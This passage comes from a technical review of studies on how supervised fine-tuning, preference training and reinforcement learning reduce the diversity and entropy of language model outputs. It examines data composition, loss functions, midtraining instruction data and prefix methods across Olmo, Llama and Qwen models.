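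The published shares differ somewhat, at 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for the maths tasks, 38 per cent for MBPP and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues may have calculated them over different sets of prompts. The two MBPP figures, 62 and 38, add to 100, so the published one could instead be the share due to removed errors. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval appears either way.

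The HumanEval result rests on very little data from the base model, which solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14 per cent) at least once in 16 attempts per problem. Instruct solved about 161. The result therefore compares the base model's solutions to a few problems, probably easy ones, with Instruct's solutions to nearly all of them. If harder problems allow a wider range of solutions, this comparison understates how much tuning narrowed the range of correct solutions.

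Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by breaking each one into its grammatical parts and scoring how little the programs overlap, so a higher score means more diversity. On HumanEval, the base model scored 0.590, Instruct 0.593 and Think 0.531. On MBPP, the scores were 0.927, 0.693 and 0.590. The paper exaggerates the loss of diversity by comparing Think's HumanEval score with a score of 0.89 for less tuned models on MBPP, a different task. Tuning made correct programs much more alike on MBPP but hardly changed their similarity on HumanEval.

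Some of the similarity could also come from memorised answers. The researchers found that 13-token sequences shared with Instruct's SFT data covered about 30 per cent of the HumanEval text and about 7 per cent of the IFEval text. A model that has seen one solution to a problem may repeat it even if tuning has not made its programs more uniform in general.

### Data or training method

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the difference between Think and Instruct that the composition of the training data determines the collapse in diversity. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but they lost diversity at different stages. Think's two teacher models were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's SFT data came from a wider set of models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

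The best evidence that data affects diversity comes from Instruct's second round of SFT, which started from Think-SFT. Think-SFT had kept 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the second round raised this to 62 per cent. SFT therefore lowered diversity in one round and raised it in the next, which would be expected if it moves a model towards the level of diversity in its training examples.

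Some of the regained variety was useful. The distance between correct algebra answers rose from 0.051 to 0.110, close to the base model's 0.119. Instruct's answers omit written-out reasoning, but this is unlikely to explain the rise, since Think-SFT scored only 0.058 when the researchers suppressed its reasoning. Summaries of forum posts became both more diverse and better, and their win rate against reference summaries rose from 32 to 72 per cent.

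In other cases the extra variety came with worse answers. Algebra accuracy fell from 76 to 56 per cent in the second round, and the win rate for CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 97 to 20 per cent. DPO later raised that win rate to 95 per cent and reduced the distance between summaries from 0.223 to 0.075. Some of the variety DPO removed from Instruct was therefore probably among poor summaries.

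Even if the second round shows that data matter, it does not show which of their features is responsible. Instruct's examples came from more teachers, but they also left out reasoning traces and added function calls, in which a model requests an action from another program. The two rounds also started from different weights. Training the base model directly on Instruct's examples would show their effect on a model that Think's data had not narrowed.

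Results on PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, are evidence that the number of teachers does not fully explain the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity on PRISM because two teachers cannot represent a wide range of perspectives, but Instruct lost the same percentage with a broader set of teachers.

Data and method are no easier to separate at the DPO stage. The two lines used the same pool of prompts but different preference pairs, and Instruct's DPO started from a more varied model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger fall in Instruct more to this starting point than to the preference data.

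Both lines also finished at nearly the same average, 38 and 34 per cent. If data composition alone set the final level, such different datasets would probably have left a larger gap. Karouzos and colleagues accordingly say in their discussion that data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up, which is a weaker claim than their main conclusion. The similar endpoints might reflect the shared methods, the Think SFT stage that both lines went through, or the overlapping DPO prompts. The averages also hide differences between tasks. Think kept 52 per cent on WildBench and Instruct kept 35, while on forum summaries Think kept 46 and Instruct kept 59.

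The researchers suggest changing the algorithm to raise the final level, for example by removing the KL penalty as in RL-Zero. However, the reinforcement learning stages of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either. RL-Zero differs from them mainly because it skipped SFT and DPO, so the comparison can't be used to judge the penalty's effect. Each line had only one training run, and data and starting weights changed together, so the study can show that data composition and diversity loss are correlated but not that one determines the other.

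### Instruction data in the base model

All these losses are measured against the base model, which may already have learned from instructions and answers. *Olmo 3* reports that instruction data and reasoning traces were deliberately included in the 100 billion tokens of midtraining to prepare the model for later tuning. About 5 per cent of the mix comes from Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, and 1.1 per cent comes from the SFT data of Tulu 3. The mix also contains reasoning traces from several models, including QwQ, which was later one of Think's two teachers. The base model had therefore already seen text from QwQ, a supposed cause of the sharp narrowing at SFT.

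The same is true of other open models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying training data, lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in OLMo 2's midtraining mix. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Instella-MoE was midtrained on the Olmo 3 mix.

When a model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders have looked for clues about it by giving the base model only its start-of-text marker. The most likely output of the base Llama-3-8B was a multiple-choice maths question followed by its answer, which suggests that its developers had included exam-like text. But the method is unreliable, since some models whose training data is documented to include instruction data produce ordinary code or articles instead.

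Instruction data in a base model's training data can make the effect of tuning look too small. Suppose a model has a branching factor of 6 after pretraining, 4 after midtraining and 2 after tuning. A comparison with the finished base model would show that tuning halved the branching factor, although it fell threefold overall and instruction data may have contributed to both steps. This might be why Yang and colleagues found the smallest overall gap between base and tuned models in OLMo 2. A milder tuning recipe would also produce a smaller gap, and their comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations.

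The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the diversity of a base model already trained on instructions and worked reasoning, so their results do not show what reinforcement learning would do to a model trained only on ordinary text. The same limitation applies to the earlier finding that the Olmo 3 base model had similar entropy on its own answers and on tuned models' answers.

Yang et al. and Karouzos et al. both start their stage comparisons from the finished base model, so neither measures the effect of midtraining. The Olmo 3 developers have published checkpoints from the end of each stage of base training, so researchers could extend the comparison to earlier stages. A fall in entropy during midtraining would still be hard to interpret, because the mix contains a lot of maths and code as well as instruction data and reasoning traces. A better test would be to midtrain the same pretrained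 checkpoint twice, once with the instruction data and reasoning traces and once with ordinary text in their place, and then put both versions through the same SFT. If instruction data narrow the base model, the first version should have lower entropy before SFT and lose less entropy during SFT.

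## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data or loss

Researchers who train their own models can change only the training stage, the examples or the loss, and so keep more variables fixed than in the Olmo 3 comparison.

### The same model after SFT and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained that SFT model with RLHF, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05 and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.

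They then drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. They measured within-prompt diversity by comparing the 16 summaries of one post, and across-prompt diversity by comparing one summary of each post. A model that always gave the same summary of a given post would score low within prompts but could score high across them, while a model that described every post in the same stock phrases would score low on both.

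RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, and slightly reduced it among summaries of different posts. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. The SFT model's summaries of one post varied in wording about as much as its summaries of different posts, so it still used a wide range of wording after training on human-written summaries.

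Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model's preferences alone, such as favouring one type of summary, could explain the loss of diversity. They drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Across posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so selecting for reward does not explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts became more alike. This test covers only the small loss across prompts. The loss within prompts was much larger, but the main comparison there includes only SFT and RLHF.

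Strengthening the KL penalty made the outputs for each prompt even less diverse. This is surprising, because a strong enough penalty should keep the model close to the SFT model, whose outputs are more varied. But a moderate increase can make the optimal policy less diverse in some cases, by shifting probability from a higher-reward answer back to one that the SFT model already favored. Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum.

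Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect this is because their diversity measures suit short outputs better than long ones. Another possible explanation is that the SFT model had already learned a narrow range of answers from its training examples, whose answers came from text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

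### Tuning on answers alone or on one task

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the usual SFT data to test how little of it a base model needs in order to follow instructions. They first replaced every instruction in the 1,030 *LIMA* examples with an empty string, so the model saw only answers, inside the usual chat format. In a second set of experiments, they kept the instructions but trained on a single task, such as writing a poem from its title.

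A language model then judged each model's answers to general requests against answers from the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50 per cent means equal quality.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
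| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not reported |

Models trained only on answers almost matched the instruction-tuned ones. Base models can apparently already pair answers with instructions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama models gave to an instruction's own answer and to an answer to a different instruction. The base model gave the correct answer the higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4 per cent of the time. A base model can rank the two answers correctly and still write neither if it gives some other kind of text a higher probability than both. The result fits the idea that tuning mainly makes answers more probable as a type of text.

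The single-task models complicate this idea, because their training did not show them what a good general answer looks like. A model tuned on maths problems still answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose, although many of its answers ended with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions did. Only the chess model mostly kept to its training task. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because chess games have few common opening moves, and so low entropy at the start.

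Instruction data in pretraining could make all these results less surprising. This is less of a concern for OLMo-7B because its developers did not deliberately include such data, though they did in the midtraining of later OLMo models.

### Three rules in place of training

The last row of the table involves no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by factors from a hand-written program:

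p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x)) / Z

Here r(w, x) is the total score that three rules give to token w after text x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

1. After n tokens of an answer, the token that ends it gets a score of 15n/250. This multiplies its probability relative to other tokens by about 20 after 50 tokens and by about 1,800 after 125.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every position. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because base models often used such words to refuse requests. Line breaks, list markers and the exclamation mark get +1.
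3. Every token already used in the answer gets −1.5, which reduces its relative probability to 22 per cent.

The rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4 to 24.4 per cent. The rate fell to 10.4 per cent without the first rule, 16.3 per cent without the second and 14.3 per cent without the third. A few adjustments that don't depend on the request are therefore enough for a basic level of instruction following. Lin and colleagues had already found that base and tuned models agree on most tokens, but that left open whether choosing which of the other tokens to change was complicated.

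This does not show that a small change is enough to concentrate a model's probabilities, because Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable token and did not measure entropy. The third rule can even make the probabilities less concentrated. Suppose a base model gives 0.97 to a word already in the answer and 0.01 to each of three others. The rule reduces the 0.97 to 0.88 and raises the entropy from 0.17 to 0.50 nats. The model still chooses the same word, so the higher entropy does not show in its answer.

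Measuring the branching factor of these models would test two explanations for the concentration. If the rule-based model followed instructions with roughly its original entropy, then following instructions would not require the concentration seen in ordinary tuned models. If poetry tuning lowered entropy on recipe requests as much as broad instruction tuning did, narrow examples of recipes could not be the cause.

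### Changing the loss while keeping the data

The theory of cross-entropy leaves open whether SFT narrows a model's outputs because the examples are narrow or because the model becomes too certain of them. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose that the model neglects rare patterns in the tuning data and forgets the variety it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with several losses.

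Focal loss addresses the neglect of rare patterns by reducing the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well. For the correct token's probability p, it is

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With focal loss at γ = 2, a token at p = 0.9 has about 3 per cent of its usual influence on the weights, while a token at p = 0.1 has about 122 per cent. Another loss, GEM, is meant to limit forgetting. It sharpens the model's predictions before comparing them with the examples, so the unsharpened predictions can stay flatter. Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a loss called TOFU, which applies the focal weights to GEM's updates.

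The table shows results averaged over three base models, Mistral-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B. Overlap is the share of words and phrases that answers to one prompt have in common, on a scale from 0 to 100, so lower values mean more varied wording. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Story overlap | Story quality | Short-task overlap | Short-task quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
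| None | 11.0 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.6 | 4.4 | 41.8 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.5 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| TOFU | 11.8 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 3.9 |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the overlap between stories, and TOFU removed nearly all of that increase with little loss of quality. This comparison includes the models before training, unlike Chen and colleagues' comparison of losses in *SED-SFT*, so it can show that cross-entropy reduced variety on this dataset.

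The other three models had already gone through some further training. Before fine-tuning, story overlap ranged from 9.3 to 24.9 across the six models. After cross-entropy training on the same data, it ranged from 22.3 to 24.8. Qwen-3-8B, which had been the most repetitive, became slightly more varied. A model's initial overlap therefore had little influence on its final overlap, as one would expect if SFT reproduces the variety of its examples. But training the same six models on the same examples with TOFU brought overlap to between 10.8 and 12.7, so the result also depends on the loss.

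It is harder to tell whether the two proposed causes are correct. Klypa and Cherednichenko infer them from the success of losses designed to counter them, but a loss can increase variety for other reasons. They prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy on temperature-scaled predictions. When the scaling parameter β is below 1, a model trained to GEM's optimum gives the same probabilities as one trained to cross-entropy's optimum and then sampled at a temperature of 1/β. If 97 per cent of examples use one word and three others share the rest equally, the first word's optimal probability is 0.97 under cross-entropy but 0.89 under GEM with β at 0.7. GEM would flatten the distribution this way even in a model that had forgotten nothing.

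Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning usually stops before this optimum, so GEM may do more than raise the temperature. Comparing GEM with the ordinary SFT model sampled at temperature 1/β would show how much more. Mixing pretraining text into the tuning data would test forgetting directly. Yun and colleagues came close to this with a single run on data that was one-third ordinary text, and the variety of short stories hardly changed.

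TOFU's results on maths are also less favourable than its results on stories. It usually increased coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer was right. But it often lowered the average success rate, the share of individual answers that were right, so some of the added variety evidently consisted of wrong answers. The paper describes such falls as slight, but for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on school maths problems, the average success rate fell from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent, while coverage rose from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent.

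### Entropy that rose after SFT

SFT does not always lower next-token entropy. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that cross-entropy loss makes a model overconfident and leaves later reinforcement learning too few options to explore. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

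| SFT method | Entropy after SFT (nats) | Maths accuracy after SFT | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| Cross-entropy with entropy bonus | 0.36 | 48.1% | not reported |
| Cross-entropy with limited updates | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

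The paper describes a collapse of entropy during SFT, yet the ordinary SFT model finished with twice the base model's entropy. Presumably entropy first rose well above the base level and then fell. A base model specialised in maths may already have low entropy on maths problems, while the DeepSeek-R1 answers used for SFT contain words such as "wait", after which the reasoning can go in several directions. If so, SFT raised entropy because the examples were less predictable than the model's own solutions.

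This is compatible with the loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think's finished answers after SFT on similar traces, because a model can vary its reasoning from token to token and still reach the same answer.

CurioSFT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, trains the model partly towards a flatter version of its own predictions. How much flatter depends on the current entropy, H:

Δ = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−2(H − 1.2)))

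where Δ is the intended increase in nats. At H = 0.1 the increase is about 0.05 nats, and at H = 2 it is about 0.42, so the method mostly leaves predictable words alone. A simple entropy bonus instead pushes every position towards a uniform distribution, including names and numbers that the model should be sure of.

These comparisons show that changing the loss can change entropy when the data stay the same. They are weaker evidence of what lowers entropy in ordinary SFT, because a term that rewards flatter predictions would raise entropy regardless of what had lowered it. Entropy also does not explain all the gains from reinforcement learning. Limiting the size of each SFT update left entropy almost unchanged, at 0.32 nats, but raised accuracy after reinforcement learning by 3.1 points.

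### Different text before each answer

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the concentration to a different feature of SFT: many recent datasets contain several answers to each prompt. They argue that these answers pull the weights in opposite directions until the model settles on one. To prevent this, they put a line such as "random state: 04127" before the instruction, with a new random number each time the example appears.

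Training on conflicting answers need not cause collapse, however. Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally common in the data, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.8. Training on one example of the first answer raises that answer's score by an amount proportional to 0.2, and training on one example of the second lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.8. Together, the two examples move the model back towards an even split. Random number prefixes do not change this target, because no number is consistently paired with one answer. If the prefixes help, they must do so by changing how training proceeds, for instance by making it harder to memorise a particular answer.

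Fan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reasoning dataset that has 16 answers per question. Compared with ordinary SFT, it raised the entropy of the final answers from 1.31 to 1.52 on one set of competition problems and from 1.28 to 1.47 on another. Accuracy rose by about one point or less on four benchmarks. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem in the first set, the share it solved at least once rose by 4.38 per cent in relative terms. The gain in variety was modest, and because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, the test provides little evidence about the original gap from the base model.

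The paper's abstract reports a much larger increase in diversity, 198.3 per cent. The largest gains in the detailed results come from adding random prefixes to the prompts of released models, without any new training. On NoveltyBench, which counts meaningfully different answers, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 1.04 to 3.41. Gains for the three released models average about 199 per cent on this benchmark, so the abstract's figure may well describe this use of prefixes and not the training method.

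Even so, the result without training shows that a tuned model can be very concentrated after one exact prompt and still give other answers after a trivial change to it. Fan and colleagues took only the most probable answer to each prefixed prompt, so all the variety came from the random numbers. If ten different numbers led a model to ten different foods, each with certainty, the entropy after any one prompt would be zero, but the pooled answers would have an entropy of 2.30 nats. Measurements that use a single wording miss this variety.

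### Interpolating between base and tuned weights

Retraining a model changes its weights and, through them, the text it writes. A more direct test of the weights would mix the two existing versions,

θ(a) = (1 − a) θ_base + a θ_tuned

and measure entropy on the same finished texts as a rises from 0 to 1. If entropy fell on base and tuned text alike, tuning would have sharpened predictions in general. If it fell only on assistant-like text, tuning would mainly have changed how the model responds to that text. The loss on each text would need checking too, because intermediate weights may simply predict badly, and a confused model can have high entropy for reasons unrelated to tuning.
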